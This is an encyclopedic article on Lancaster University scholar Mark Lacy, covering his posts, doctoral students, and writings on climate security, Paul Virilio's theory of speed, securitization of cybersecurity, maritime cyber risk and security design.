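# Mark Lacy: career and writings on technology, speed and war

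## Career at Lancaster University

Mark Lacy is a senior lecturer in international relations at Lancaster University, in north-west England, who writes about how technology changes security and war. His first book, published in 2005, was about climate change. In 2006 he and Peter Wilkin edited a collection on information and global politics. He then wrote a study of Paul Virilio, the French theorist of speed, and in 2023 published a book on war up to 2049. His textbook, *Future Warfare*, is due in January 2027. Lacy has also written on cybersecurity with Daniel Prince, a computer scientist at Lancaster. Another of his subjects is what designers and artists might bring to security and war, which Ben Zweibelson, who took a doctorate at Lancaster, also works on.

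All of Lacy's well-documented posts are at Lancaster University. For some years he had two jobs there at once, teaching theory in a politics department and helping to run a security institute that worked with police, companies and the armed forces.

### Realism and its critics

International relations (IR) is the academic study of politics between states and other actors across borders. Realism, its best-known school, explains world politics as a competition between states for power and survival. No government stands above the states, so each has to defend itself. Realists therefore pay most attention to armies, alliances and the balance of power.

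Critical security studies examines who defines a threat, who is protected and at whose expense. If a river delta flooded more each year, a realist would typically treat the flooding as background unless it shifted power between states. A critical scholar would ask why the people in the delta count for less, as a matter of security, than a neighbouring country's new tanks.

Lacy works on the critical side of international relations. The subtitle of his 2005 book is *International Relations and the Limits of Realism*, and his publication list at Lancaster University includes a 2008 article on John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, two of the most prominent American realists. His staff profile, *Dr Mark Lacy*, lists critical security studies first among the subjects in which he would like to supervise doctorates, ahead of European social theory and digital geopolitics. He also writes there that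 he is interested in what "intellectuals from outside the discipline" can add to the understanding of war. These have mostly been French theorists. He wrote a book on Virilio, and one of the projects in the profile draws on Jean Baudrillard, who wrote about images and simulation, to help understand information war and AI.

The same profile lists two other projects. One concerns the "gray zone", or sub-threshold conflict, which covers hostile acts such as sabotage or hacking that are kept below the level that would start open war. The other is about science fiction, particularly cyberpunk. Lacy is interested in what novels and films add to debates about future war, and in how armed forces now use science fiction to think about uncertain futures. Parts of the profile are some years old, as it still describes the 2023 book as a work in progress titled *WAR 2049*.

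### Posts and departments

Lacy has a PhD in international relations, according to the biographical note in *The Future of Maritime Cyber Security* (2015), a report he wrote with Oliver Fitton, Daniel Prince and Basil Germond. The note does not include the university or the year of the degree.

His first publication, in 2000, was a review in the journal *Environmental Ethics* of a book by the political theorist Timothy Luke on capitalism, democracy and ecology. Over the next two years he reviewed the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's *Liquid Modernity*, wrote on *Jurassic Park* and environmental politics, and published an article on "risk society", the idea that modern societies organise themselves around the dangers they produce. He first referred to war in a title in 2003, in an article on cinema and moral anxiety. He therefore came to the subject from green political thought and social theory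 rather than from strategic studies, the field that produces most writing about future weapons.

There is little evidence for his first Lancaster post. The bookseller LoveReading describes him, in an undated author note, as a lecturer in the Department of Politics and International Relations. According to Lancaster University's *Politics, Philosophy and Religion*, the university merged that department with Philosophy and Religious Studies in 2010 to form a single department. If the note is right, Lacy was a lecturer at Lancaster by 2010 at the latest.

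He later became a senior lecturer in the merged department. The university's profiles give the rank and leave out the date of promotion.

The third affiliation is the School of Global Affairs, which appears in the author note for *Future Warfare* at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. On 1 August 2025 Lancaster University replaced the nine departments of its arts and social sciences faculty with four schools, as part of a project to streamline the faculty's operations. Lacy's subject moved into the School of Global Affairs, which took in history, international relations, languages, philosophy, politics and religion. The school's first head was Caron Gentry, who came from Northumbria University and is known for research on terrorism and gender. Both of Lacy's changes of department resulted from university reorganisations, and his rank stayed the same through the second.

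### Security Lancaster

Lacy's other job was at Security Lancaster, the university's research institute for security. Pauline Neville-Jones, a former UK minister for security and counter-terrorism, opened it in October 2012. Lancaster University's *Opening of security centre* (2012) names Paul Taylor and Awais Rashid as the institute's joint directors and lists cyber security, social unrest, radicalisation and the interviewing of vulnerable witnesses among its subjects. It also mentions close working relationships with BT, Cisco, the police and the security services. Lancaster had just become one of eight British universities named an Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research. GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, is one of the two bodies that award this status.

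The institute has since grown. Security Lancaster's *About Us* reports 120 staff from 15 academic departments and two priority areas, cybersecurity and "security futures".

Lacy was an Associate Director of the institute and led its security futures theme. Lancaster University describes the theme as a space for people from different disciplines to examine the ethical, economic, legal and technical implications of new technologies. The theme also covered moral panics and the "optimism or fear" in debates about these technologies. I think this second part of the brief better explains why a critical scholar would take the job.

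 A theme lead with that brief could study how a threat comes to look frightening as well as how to stop it.

Before Security Lancaster, Lacy helped set up a theme year at the university called "New Sciences of Protection: Designing Safe Living", which brought designers, technologists and social scientists together to work on emerging security problems.

In *The future of digital disrupters* (2013), Lacy and Prince asked what a "digital divide" would mean once even the poorest young Europeans carried smart devices. They wrote a short story about an event in 2020 to provoke discussion. They concluded that technical means of managing discontented young people would probably fail, and that governments might have to face the underlying social and economic questions.

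The maritime report began with a workshop in Swindon on 15 July 2014. Lancaster University records that the Ministry of Defence's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), hosted it and that people from industry, government and the armed forces attended. The four authors then divided the problem into information, technology and people. For each, they described present traits, projected them forward as trends and drew recommendations from them. They finished with three fictional versions of shipping in 2035. In the best one, crews on humanitarian missions print replacement parts at sea. In the middle one, saboteurs have tampered with the designs for printed goods and put soldiers in danger. In the worst, unrest in countries that make clothes shuts down ports through factory blockades and digital disruption.

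The scenarios were meant to get practitioners talking about dangers they had not planned for. They are not forecasts in a strict sense, and the authors attached no probabilities to them. They provide little evidence about 2035, but they are a useful record of method because Lacy went on using scenarios in his later books.

Lancaster University lists two further projects from these years. In July 2013 Security Futures paid for three days of work on international law and cyber warfare, with Lacy as a co-investigator. In February and March 2020 he and Prince carried out a seven-week project on unconventional defence methods in conventional organisations for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

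The dates of Lacy's associate directorship are uncertain. He held the title by January 2015, when the maritime report came out. A Lancaster University author note for a 2013 article of his also gives the title, but the note is undated and could be later. The end date is even less certain because the university's web pages differ. One still lists him as "Associate Director: Security Lancaster" above a list of his activities that runs to February 2025. His main staff profile gives only "Senior Lecturer", and the institute's *Leadership Team* page lists Germond and Prince as co-directors and does not include Lacy.

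An older version of the leadership page also omits him, and it places Germond in the Department of Politics, Philosophy and Religion, so its text probably predates August 2025. The role had most likely lapsed by then, and nobody updated the heading on the other pages. But neither version of the leadership page lists any associate directors, so the institute may have stopped showing them or abolished the post.

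### Teaching and editing

Lacy's profile lists four courses, all of which still have the old department's code, PPR. Judging by their titles, "The Politics of Global Danger" and "Theorizing Security and War" are closer to his research than the broader "Politics and Governance in the Contemporary World" and "Understanding Security and Global Politics".

He is also an editor of the academic book series Routledge Studies in Conflict, Security and Technology. Routledge published his book on Virilio in another series, PRIO New Security Studies.

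Outside teaching, his recent engagements have mostly been about future war. In April 2024 he gave an invited talk on theorising future conflict, and in September he spoke at a workshop called "Imagining Future War". In February 2025 he and a colleague, A.-S. Maass, hosted a public lecture on how Russia has adapted its way of fighting since the Cold War.

### Doctoral students

Six doctoral theses in the university's repository carry Lacy's name beside the student's, according to Lancaster University's *Items where Author is "Lacy, Mark"*.

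| Year | Student | Subject | Other staff listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adrian Venables | Power projection and maritime security in a digital age | Daniel Prince |
| 2020 | Muneeb Hafiz | Race, racism and Islamophobia in modern Britain, through the work of Achille Mbembe | None |
| 2021 | Ben Zweibelson | The military design movement | None |
| 2025 | Anna Dyson | Drones as a source of ambiguous influence | Daniel Prince |
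| 2025 | Oliver Fitton | The consequences of gray-zone geopolitics, and an alternative | None |
| 2025 | Matt Hanley | Authority, access and cross-border conservation in the Greater Virunga landscape | Frances Cleaver |

The repository lists the staff as additional authors without stating their role. They were almost certainly supervisors, since a student writes a PhD thesis alone and the extra names all belong to academics. This fits an undated page on which Lancaster University credits Lacy with nine postgraduate research students without naming them.

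Four of the six theses are about war and security. Three of those concern a technology or tactic that blurs the line between war and peace or between near and far. The fourth, Zweibelson's, is subtitled "Postmodern comedians of war" and is about a movement that brings methods from design, art and philosophy into military planning.

Fitton's case is the best documented. He was already a doctoral candidate in 2013, when he and Lacy wrote *The Syrian Electronic Army is rewriting the rules of war* for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The Syrian Electronic Army was a group of hackers who supported the Assad government. That year it took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that an explosion had injured President Obama. Trading software processed the post as news, and the Dow Jones index fell 143 points before recovering within minutes.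 Lacy and Fitton argued that the danger lay in the connections between systems, because a cheap attack on one could spread to the others, and that a group no longer needed a superpower's budget to do this.

In 2015 Fitton's stated research topic was still this kind of attack, in which a hacker deceives people instead of breaking machines. When he finished a decade later, his thesis was about the gray zone in general. Lacy's interests had also moved from cybersecurity towards sub-threshold conflict, although the titles alone do not show who influenced whom.

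The remaining two theses have little to do with weapons. Hanley wrote about who controls land and wildlife in a conservation area that crosses the borders of Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, a subject close to the environmental politics Lacy started from. Hafiz used the work of Mbembe, a Cameroonian philosopher, to study Islamophobia in Britain. Lacy uses Virilio in the same way, drawing on a thinker from outside IR to examine who is protected and who is treated as the threat.

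## Books on climate, information and speed, 2005 to 2014

Lacy's first book, *Security and Climate Change* (2005), is mostly an argument with the realist school of international relations, especially John Mearsheimer, whose *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* had appeared in 2001. It contains little about the climate itself. Lacy had come to the subject through articles on risk society and film, which dealt with the dangers modern societies create for themselves and how people picture danger. In the book, he asked why security scholars ranked a self-made danger like climate change so low.

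### Climate change and the limits of realism

Realists call a threat first-order if it could destroy a great power, as an invading army might, and they think a sensible state puts its strength into meeting such threats. They call lesser threats second-order. In *Ilmastonmuutos* (2006), a review of the book for the Finnish journal *Terra*, Tynkkynen explains that realists see climate change as second-order at most because they doubt it could end the existence of a great power. This ranking follows from what realists set out to protect, so better climate science would change it only by showing that a great power might collapse.

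Realists also have trouble with the remedy for climate change, because cutting emissions takes cooperation between governments and realists expect states to look after themselves. Lacy describes how they dismissed global governance and dialogue as utopian. He calls this a dangerous contradiction, since a theory meant to provide security limits how people think about new risks.

He then attributes the ranking's persistence to a "network of realism" that includes scholars, the American foreign-policy elite, free-market think tanks and industry lobby groups. Its members stressed scientific uncertainty and called for more research, which could delay a decision indefinitely. They trusted technology to solve whatever problems warming caused, so they wanted to protect the economic growth they thought invention required. They also warned that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions,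 would weaken the United States. Lacy's main example is Bill Clinton's presidency. Clinton supported Kyoto and spoke of "globalization with a human face", and opponents portrayed him as a dreamer who was neglecting the national interest.

Lacy thinks scholars who want to be relevant write about what officials worry about, and officials then cite the scholars as evidence that these are the real dangers. He proposes planning for the worst case and treating new kinds of threat as security matters. Realists already assume the worst about a rival's intentions, but they want certainty about the climate.

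The book had at least two reviews, and neither was favorable. Tynkkynen thought Lacy repeated himself and spent too long attacking realists when he could have built on a large body of good critical research. She wondered whether he was himself guilty of the "offensive realism" he accused Mearsheimer of. (Offensive realism is Mearsheimer's theory that great powers seek as much power as they can get.) She also found almost nothing on securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. That is a serious gap in a book that argues for putting climate change on the security agenda, because a critical scholar might object to the results if governments handled the climate as they handle terrorism.

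Tynkkynen noticed the same great-power arguments in Russian climate policy and suggested that rhetoric and posturing could explain a good deal of them. If Russian officials made these arguments without help from Mearsheimer or American think tanks, Lacy's network explains less than he thought.

The Woodrow Wilson Center's review of *The Winds of Change* (2007) is harsher. It covers Lacy's book together with one by Eugene Linden on climate and the fall of civilisations. The reviewer, who was not a realist either, called the climate discussion "almost an afterthought" and objected to Mearsheimer being lumped in with ExxonMobil. Mearsheimer had opposed the Iraq war as contrary to the national interest, and Lacy had written that this was no "significant disagreement" with the Bush administration. The reviewer thought that plainly wrong, and argued that realists would probably accept the science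 and deny only that warming threatens the survival of great powers. The reviewer did agree with Lacy on two points. Realists claim to describe how states behave, yet many also advise states how to behave, which would be unnecessary if the description always held. They had also underplayed new kinds of threat, partly because they thought of security problems only as armed attacks by one state on another.

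These objections weaken Lacy's claim about a network more than his argument about ranking. Mearsheimer's stand on Iraq shows that members of the supposed network disagreed about a war, which is about as large a disagreement as security policy allows. But the reviewer defends the realists by arguing that warming won't destroy a great power. That is the same ranking Lacy complained of, and the two sides mostly differ over whose survival counts.

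### An excess of information

Lacy and Wilkin's *Global Politics in the Information Age* (2006) is a collection of nine essays with an introduction by Lacy. Peter Wilkin, then Reader in Communication at Brunel University, co-wrote two of the essays, one on communication and class conflict in Brazil and one on how movements use new communications to resist states and companies.

Catalogues differ on the order of the book's editors and its publication date. The publisher lists Lacy first and gives May 2006. The Portobello Bookshop lists the editors in the opposite order and gives 18 May 2006, while Texas A&M University's library catalogue lists Lacy first and gives 2005. The printed copies probably carry the 2005 date and reached shops late. The publisher's details are safer to cite.

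The contributors came from international relations, political economy, sociology and media studies. Timothy Luke, the political theorist whose book Lacy had reviewed in 2000, wrote on the Bush administration's rhetoric of evil after the attacks of 11 September 2001. James Compton wrote on the convergence of military and media language. Other chapters cover online news, intellectual property, financial markets and corporate propaganda. According to the description of the 2011 paperback of *Global Politics in the Information Age*, the editors wanted to rethink the view that an information society simply closes down resistance, while also tracing the new kinds of power it makes possible.

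Lacy called his introduction "The excess of information", which most likely refers to a problem he had already described in the climate book. When people have far too much information, of very uneven quality, a lobby group can hide a fact by surrounding it with reports that contradict it, instead of suppressing it as it would have to if information were scarce. Because few readers can check all the reports and a politician can always ask for another study, more information makes a decision less likely.

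Olsson (2007) reviewed the collection in *New Media & Society*, so it reached media scholars as well as people in Lacy's field.

### Paul Virilio and dromology

Lacy cited Virilio among other theorists in the climate book, and later wrote a book about him, *Security, Technology and Global Politics: Thinking with Virilio*. Routledge dates it 2014, but Lancaster University lists it under 2015.

Paul Virilio (1932–2018) was a French urbanist and theorist who grew up during the Second World War. Lacy recounts his life in *Paul Virilio (1932–2018)*, an essay that Verso published on its website in September 2018, days after Virilio's death. A German patrol shot a girl from his neighbourhood, and he later said the war had left him feeling that the world was no more permanent than a film set. He became obsessed with the concrete bunkers on the Atlantic coast, and between 1963 and 1966 he and the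 architect Claude Parent built a church at Nevers. They parted after the student revolt of May 1968, during which Virilio had joined the occupation of the Paris universities. Parent later designed nuclear power stations and called Virilio "Mr Catastrophe".

Virilio studied how speed affects politics and war, and called the subject dromology, from *dromos*, a race. The American philosopher Douglas Kellner explains in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, an essay from the late 1990s, that Virilio thought historians had paid too much attention to wealth and too little to speed. Whoever moves faster can seize land, markets and information before others react, so control of speed brings money and power.

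For most of history, societies had more ways to slow things down than to speed them up. City walls slowed armies, and laws slowed people. Engines and the telegraph changed this in the nineteenth century, and Virilio described modernity as a move from the age of the brake to the age of the accelerator. Missiles can now cross the distances that used to protect cities, so states compete over time rather than territory, which Virilio called "chronopolitics". This harms democracy because people need time to argue and agree, and a government with only minutes to respond to a warning will not consult anyone.

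### Movement, vision and the accident

In the 2018 essay Lacy sorts Virilio's work into movement, vision and the accident, and he explains the first two through Paris.

Nineteenth-century Paris was crowded and rebellious. Police needed to cross it quickly, and revolutionaries could stop them by blocking a street. Virilio held that the planners of the period were very concerned with security and made boulevards too wide to barricade. The wide streets also helped traders. Virilio applied the same idea to whole countries. He argued that states could fight wars on an industrial scale once they could move ever more people and things across ever larger territories at rising speed.

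The race continued after railways, as armies wanted faster vehicles and then machines that moved faster than any person could. It leads to nuclear weapons, and Lacy stresses Virilio's worry that deterrence carries the risk of an accident. He sees the same pressure in the Third Offset Strategy, an American plan of the 2010s to keep a military lead through new technology. Its supporters feared that rivals would get robotics, machine learning or cyberweapons first, so they felt they had to hurry, whether or not anyone could control the results.

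Street lighting made parts of Paris safer at night and opened them to business, but it also made the people there visible to the police. Virilio traced a history of surveillance from the castle turret to the street lamp, the CCTV camera and the drone that watches daily life from above. In Lacy's summary of Virilio, this history continues with big data and artificial intelligence, which police and armies hope will give them more insight into how people behave.

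Virilio called the military side of this the "logistics of perception". Logistics normally means getting food, fuel and ammunition to an army, and Virilio thought images had become a supply of the same kind. An army has to collect them and get them to someone who can act on them, and the side that sees faster and in more detail has an advantage. Kellner follows the history from the use of film in the First World War to the fighter pilot who trusts machines to see, reading the battle from a windscreen display, a radar screen and a video screen. Civilians also watch war through screens, and Virilio warned in the 1990s that someone could disinform television viewers by flooding them with contradictory information. This is close to the "excess of information" of 2006, and shows how much Lacy had already taken from Virilio, or at least how well the two matched.

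Virilio's best-known idea is the accident. He argued that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck, and that the same goes for planes and plane crashes. He proposed that every museum hall of machines should have a hall of accidents beside it. The integral accident happens when the machines are connected. *A Grey Ecology is Needed Now More Than Ever*, an essay on Virilio, explains this most simply, saying that the accident used to happen in one place and now happens here and there. Virilio considered a stock-market crash a small preview of the integral accident.

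Lacy does not apply the Paris example to this third theme, but it can be extended to it. If one company's software ran the trains, street lights and card payments in Paris, London and Tokyo, a faulty update would stop these services in all three cities on the same morning, without any attack. The false report about President Obama that briefly sank the Dow Jones index in 2013, which Lacy and Fitton wrote about, spread in the same way. But hackers planted that report deliberately, and Virilio's vocabulary does not distinguish very well between a fault and an attack, a difference that is important to anyone who has to prevent either.

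The last chapter before the conclusion of the 2014 book takes its title, "The University of Disaster", from Virilio's late writing. Lacy uses it to criticise his own discipline, international relations (IR). During the Vietnam war, Hans Morgenthau, one of the founders of IR, and the political theorist Hannah Arendt described how officials became captivated by the war machine they ran. Lacy thinks IR sidelined this work as the discipline grew more technocratic. His criticism is more precise here than in 2005 because Morgenthau was himself a realist, so Lacy no longer has to treat every realist as part of the problem.

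### Endo-colonization

Endo-colonization means that a state conquers and controls its own population as it would a colony abroad. Virilio reasoned that nuclear weapons had made war between great powers nearly impossible, and that the military elite therefore turned towards crowds, networks and failed states. This argument can easily sound like a claim that generals conspire to invent enemies so they can keep their jobs, and Lacy (2014) admits in *Security, Technology and Global Politics* that some of Virilio's remarks encourage that reading.

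Lacy offers a less conspiratorial explanation. Citizens want safety and ask for more protection, and engineers and others in the "protection sciences" design new devices to provide it. The phrase recalls the theme year Lacy had helped to organise at Lancaster. The media spread the same fear or anger to millions of people at once, which Virilio called the "synchronization of affect". Lacy writes that he too was caught up in it at times. But he argues that while governments may respond to public rage, they have strategic, economic and ethical reasons to hold back. He uses the French theorist Félix Guattari to argue that capitalist states do not want collective emotion to run out of control.

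Lacy thinks people fear terrorism, but that their steadier fear is of the poor, immigrants and minorities, whom the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman described as the "human waste" of the global economy. Some of this fear is distorted, and some responds to real insecurity. In his chapter on cities, Lacy describes the "overexposed city", where police and security services try to make all movement visible.

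Lacy also treats the opposite case fairly. His first chapter opens with Patrick Farley's online comic *The Spiders*, in which a young woman in a suburban bedroom steers a small robot through a United Nations weapons inspection while more than six million people watch through her device. A man who means to kill the chief inspector breaks down when 300 million viewers see his face. Lacy calls the future in the comic "both seductive and convincing". He then discusses a real example, the Satellite Sentinel Project, which George Clooney helped found. It used commercial satellites to look for signs of mass violence along the border between northern and southern Sudan, and aimed to report within 24 to 36 hours. In both cases ordinary people watch soldiers and officials, which reverses the usual direction of surveillance.

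### Is Virilio too negative?

Kellner admired Virilio's work on war, cinema and the machines that see for people, but objected to his treatment of technology in general, especially new information technologies. He thought Virilio took military technology as the model for all technology and described computers as if they were weapons, with talk of an "information bomb" and its fallout. Kellner called the result one-sided and technophobic. He wrote that Virilio overlooked capitalism, never stated the values behind his criticism, and had "little agency or politics" in his work. Kellner saw technology as something that governments and companies try to control and other groups try to use for their own ends, and he thought Virilio left out that struggle.

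Cubitt (2020) disagrees in *Virilio and Total Thought*, arguing that Virilio was an epistemological determinist rather than a technological one, meaning roughly that he thought ways of knowing drive events more than machines do. That may be a better description, but it barely answers Kellner's complaint about agency, since people can be as powerless against a way of knowing as against a machine.

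Lacy replies that the negativity has a purpose, because politicians and engineers fall into "magical thinking" about technology and someone has to describe what could go wrong. He titles the conclusion of the 2014 book "Virilio's Negativity" and finds the political force of the work in the questions Virilio leaves behind. In 2018 he added that Virilio had worked for the homeless in Paris and still believed that people could build something different.

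Part of this argument succeeds. Virilio said in an interview that he tried "to reveal tendencies" and did not claim to define the situation, so it is unfair to read every alarming sentence as a forecast. Kellner himself accepted that harsh criticism was a useful antidote to the hype of the 1990s. Some of Kellner's hopes also look mistaken now. He expected a "Microsoft capitalism" that was less violent and more ecological than the military kind, and he gave disinformation little weight. By 2018 Lacy could point to election hacking and fake news as problems Virilio had foreseen.

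That kind of credit is easy to earn, however, because a writer who predicts many disasters will be right about some of them. Several of Virilio's predictions are also too vague to check. Lacy concedes that he is unsure what Virilio meant by telling Europe and America to look to Africa for their future. Virilio's record on the Soviet Union is mixed. Kellner notes that Virilio saw signs of a break-up as early as 1976 but then overrated Soviet military power in the 1980s.

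The reply mostly fails on agency. Lacy's account of endo-colonization includes citizens, engineers and the media, which answers the charge that Virilio blamed everything on the military. But nearly all of them favour more control, and the account has no group with both the motive and the means to resist it. Virilio's work for the homeless is relevant to his character but doesn't fill this gap in the theory. The book's best answer to Kellner is the Satellite Sentinel Project, in which campaigners used a military technology for their own purposes. Lacy uses the project, along with the comic, mainly to introduce the optimism that Virilio distrusted, when he could have used it to show where Virilio was wrong.

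There seems to be no journal review of the 2014 book that takes up the question. Routledge prints warm endorsements from Luke, Brad Evans and James Der Derian, who all have some connection to Lacy's work. Luke had written for the 2006 collection, Evans later co-edited a volume with a chapter by Lacy on Virilio, and Lacy discusses Der Derian's *Virtuous War* in the book itself. Luke's endorsement is the most interesting, because Lacy's first chapter quotes an earlier complaint by Luke and Gearóid Ó Tuathail that Virilio's rhetoric "tends toward overstatement and hyperbole".

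## Joint work on cybersecurity and design

Daniel Prince is a professor of cyber security at Lancaster University and the colleague Lacy has written with most often. According to Lancaster University's *Professor Daniel Prince*, he wrote his doctoral thesis on ad hoc networks, which devices form by connecting directly to one another, and now specialises in cyber risk and network security. Before joining Security Lancaster, he ran the university's master's course in cyber security, where he taught penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points).

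Prince and Lacy wrote a 2013 report on young people and digital disruption and a 2018 article on the politics of cybersecurity. They also worked on shipping with Oliver Fitton, then a doctoral student, and Basil Germond, a Lancaster specialist in naval affairs.

### Securitization and cybersecurity

A reviewer of Lacy's climate book had complained that it contained almost nothing on securitization, or how an issue becomes a security threat. Lacy and Prince (2018) deal with the subject directly in *Securitization and the global politics of cybersecurity*. They start from a 2009 article by Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, who asked how computer problems become threats to the state, the nation or the economy.

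Hansen and Nissenbaum used the word hypersecuritization for exaggerating a threat so much that the response becomes excessive. Since the predicted disaster hasn't happened yet, people who warn of it invoke past ones, with phrases such as "electronic Pearl Harbor" and "cyber 9/11". Technification means an issue comes to depend on the authority of computer scientists and policy experts, so outsiders feel unqualified to question it. Hansen and Nissenbaum also described "everyday security practices", which treat each computer user as both a partner in security and a possible danger.

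Hansen and Nissenbaum thought cybersecurity was especially powerful because it takes issues out of ordinary politics twice, first by treating them as security matters and then as technical ones. A government that wanted to read everyone's email could say that the country was in danger and that only engineers could judge how much. Hansen and Nissenbaum illustrated the theory with events in Estonia in 2007. They wanted international relations scholars to learn the main technical methods, and computer scientists to learn the politics of what they design.

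Lacy and Prince call countering exaggerated threats the primary task, but add that experts can also obscure real dangers. They take the phrase "organized irresponsibility" from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who was writing about how officials, managers and researchers negotiate what counts as rational and safe. An organisation that digitises for speed and savings may never examine the weaknesses it creates, and the people who dominate its technical discussions may keep others from raising them. The main example is the May 2017 ransomware attack on Britain's National Health Service. Some NHS trusts had not followed security recommendations, and hospitals cancelled 6,900 appointments.

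They therefore also ask IR scholars to study how experts inside organisations decide what is safe, and which concerns those experts leave out. They want more research on cybersecurity in particular non-Western places, which Western debate and films mostly treat as sources of villains. They suggest studying mobile-money crime in Ghana and Nigeria, Mexican drug cartels' use of technology, and the conflict over bloggers in Bangladesh.

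Much of the article sorts the debate into three positions. The "cyber catastrophist" thinks digital disaster is possible and that governments underestimate it. Some catastrophists fear attackers, especially small groups that the threat of retaliation won't deter. Others, including Virilio, expect disaster to come from the systems societies build. This distinction corrects a weakness in Virilio's vocabulary, which barely distinguishes attacks from faults.

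The "digital realist" replies that states will use computers for spying, sabotage and subversion but rarely for violence. On this view, small groups can't afford weapons like Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme. The "techno-optimist" trusts better software, training and law to handle most problems, and worries more that governments will use security to justify watching their citizens. An optimist would point to the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, when criminals tried to transfer $951 million. The bank had no firewall and connected to the international payment network through second-hand $10 switches.

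Lacy and Prince want scholars to move between these positions as technology and politics change. They mention one expert who felt like a catastrophist in one organisation and an optimist in another. They report several such remarks from unnamed professionals, but don't say how many people they spoke to. Moving between positions is reasonable, but it leaves the reader with no way to tell a neglected danger from an inflated one. Their own cases suggest they could have asked whether there is a specific weakness that someone could fix. The hospitals and the bank had such weaknesses, while a warning about an electronic Pearl Harbor usually doesn't identify any.

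The university submitted *Securitization and the global politics of cybersecurity* to the 2021 national research assessment under computer science and marked it as interdisciplinary. This is a small sign that the article reached computer scientists, who were half of the audience Hansen and Nissenbaum had in mind.

### Reports on young people and shipping

The 2013 report came out of a workshop with Bold Creative, a London media company, and Digital Disruption, a project that taught young people to judge what they saw online. Lacy and Prince based much of it on Moore's Law, which they took to mean that every 18 months computing power doubles or its price halves. They calculated that a child born in 2013 could buy the power of a $250 million supercomputer for the price of an iPad before turning 30. Poverty would then no longer keep anyone from causing serious disruption.

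They defined a digital disrupter as someone, not necessarily a criminal, whose acts fall outside existing laws and norms. Their cases included the English riots of 2011, the hacker group Anonymous and the activist Aaron Swartz. To imagine future disrupters, they rated invented characters on how far each conformed, both to society and in their use of technology. They then asked what sudden change in circumstances might push each character to act.

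Two of the characters, GraffitiBoy and SearchGirl, are equally gifted teenagers who live on the same London street. She goes to a well-equipped school run by a search company, and he just misses a place there. He joins a gang that attacks the city's computer systems, while she writes a data-mining algorithm that the authorities adopt. The algorithm wrongly identifies her parents as abusers and later leads the police to him. She discovers a flaw in it, he later works out how to exploit the flaw, and she uses a network of hijacked computers to corrupt the government's data. The police arrest the wrong people, supply chains fail and the government declares a state of emergency.

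The report's first principle is that policymakers can't count on a digital divide to keep disaffected groups from causing disruption. The plot only partly supports this, since the final attack depends on a privileged insider who wrote the code. It better supports the authors' doubts about technical control, because the government's own system turns its most successful pupil against it.

The work on shipping produced a 2014 working paper, *Cyber operations in the maritime environment*, and a report in January 2015. The report is probably a revision of the paper, because its file still has the paper's title and a version number.

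*The Future of Maritime Cyber Security*, which Lacy wrote with three others, argues that digital connections have extended the littoral, the coastal zone that navies plan around. An engineer far inland can now monitor a ship's engine as if on board, so an attacker can reach the ship through the engineer's office. Software also ages faster than ships. Microsoft supported Windows XP for 13 years, while the Royal Navy's new aircraft carriers were meant to last 50. Crews were also becoming easier to reach, since a sailor with an internet connection can be tricked or blackmailed from anywhere.

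Much of the report's advice is practical, such as removing unneeded software, keeping backup systems and rehearsing for cyberattacks as operators do for fires. The report also predicts that cheap attacks will end the era of long-lived ships. Fitton repeated the point in a news release from Lancaster University (2015), questioning whether builders should spend billions on vessels that one well-informed person with a laptop might disable. This is much less convincing because, as the same report explains, attacking a ship's systems takes detailed knowledge of its hardware and software and a copy of them to test the attack on, and few people with a laptop have either.

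Germond and Prince continued to work on the subject. *Cyber maritime* (Germond, Burton and colleagues, 2024) called it a priority for Britain. Prince was a co-author of the paper, but Lacy was not.

### The Syrian Electronic Army

Lacy and Fitton's article for The Conversation gives a better example of a cheap attack with large effects. It begins with *Dragon Day*, a film in which China disables American infrastructure, and then turns to the Syrian Electronic Army, a group with far less money that started among Facebook users in 2011. The group denied being state-sponsored, and observers disagreed about its relationship with the Assad government.

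The group mostly used phishing, tricking people into giving away their login details. It took over social media accounts, defaced websites and redirected web addresses to its own page. Lacy and Fitton thought most of this was a nuisance, except for the false report about President Obama, which came days after the Boston marathon bombing and briefly wiped about $136.5 billion off the stock market.

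The hackers relied on news agency staff who could be fooled, a Twitter login protected only by a password, and trading software that acted on a single post, so they did not need to break into a stock exchange. Each weakness seemed tolerable on its own, but together they produced what Lacy and Fitton called a "cascade effect".

Lacy and Fitton concede that the crash was probably unintended. The group therefore showed that a false post could move the market, but not that the group could move it at will. They call such holes "nearly impossible to plug", but also report that Twitter hurried to introduce a second login step and that financial firms had to re-examine their trading software.

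A press record at Lancaster University dates the article to 10 September 2014, which is probably a year too late. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Syrian Electronic Army’s Media War* (2013) reported the Associated Press attack that April, within days of it. The authors place the attack "earlier this year", so they must have written the article in 2013.

### Online control in Bangladesh

Lacy and the anthropologist Nayanika Mookherjee followed up the suggestion about Bangladesh in a 2020 article in *Contributions to Indian Sociology*. It is about the control of "virtual" streets and the "image of the state". Its main title, "Firing Canons to Kill Mosquitoes", suggests a government overreacting to small threats, which is close to what Hansen and Nissenbaum meant by hypersecuritization.

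"Democracy in Scare Quotes", a chapter on the "granularity of control" in what it calls a hybrid state, followed in 2021. Lacy and Prince had used "granular" in 2018 to describe security measures that reach down to the individual. These are the only works about a single country outside the West in Lancaster University's list of Lacy's publications.

### From museum exhibits to military planning

Lacy wrote about design before he wrote about cybersecurity. In 2008 the journal *Security Dialogue* published his article on "SAFE: Design Takes on Risk", an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. He linked the exhibition to the "control society", Gilles Deleuze's idea of a society governed by continuous monitoring.

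In 2011 Lacy and the IR theorist Cynthia Weber published "Securing by design". As Öberg (2018) summarises their argument in *Warfare as design*, security design can take the politics out of a problem by building in somebody's picture of how society should look, but it also calls for creativity and invention. A park bench with armrests that stop people from sleeping on it restricts who can use the park, though it looks like just a choice of furniture. Another designer could use the same skills to make a shelter instead.

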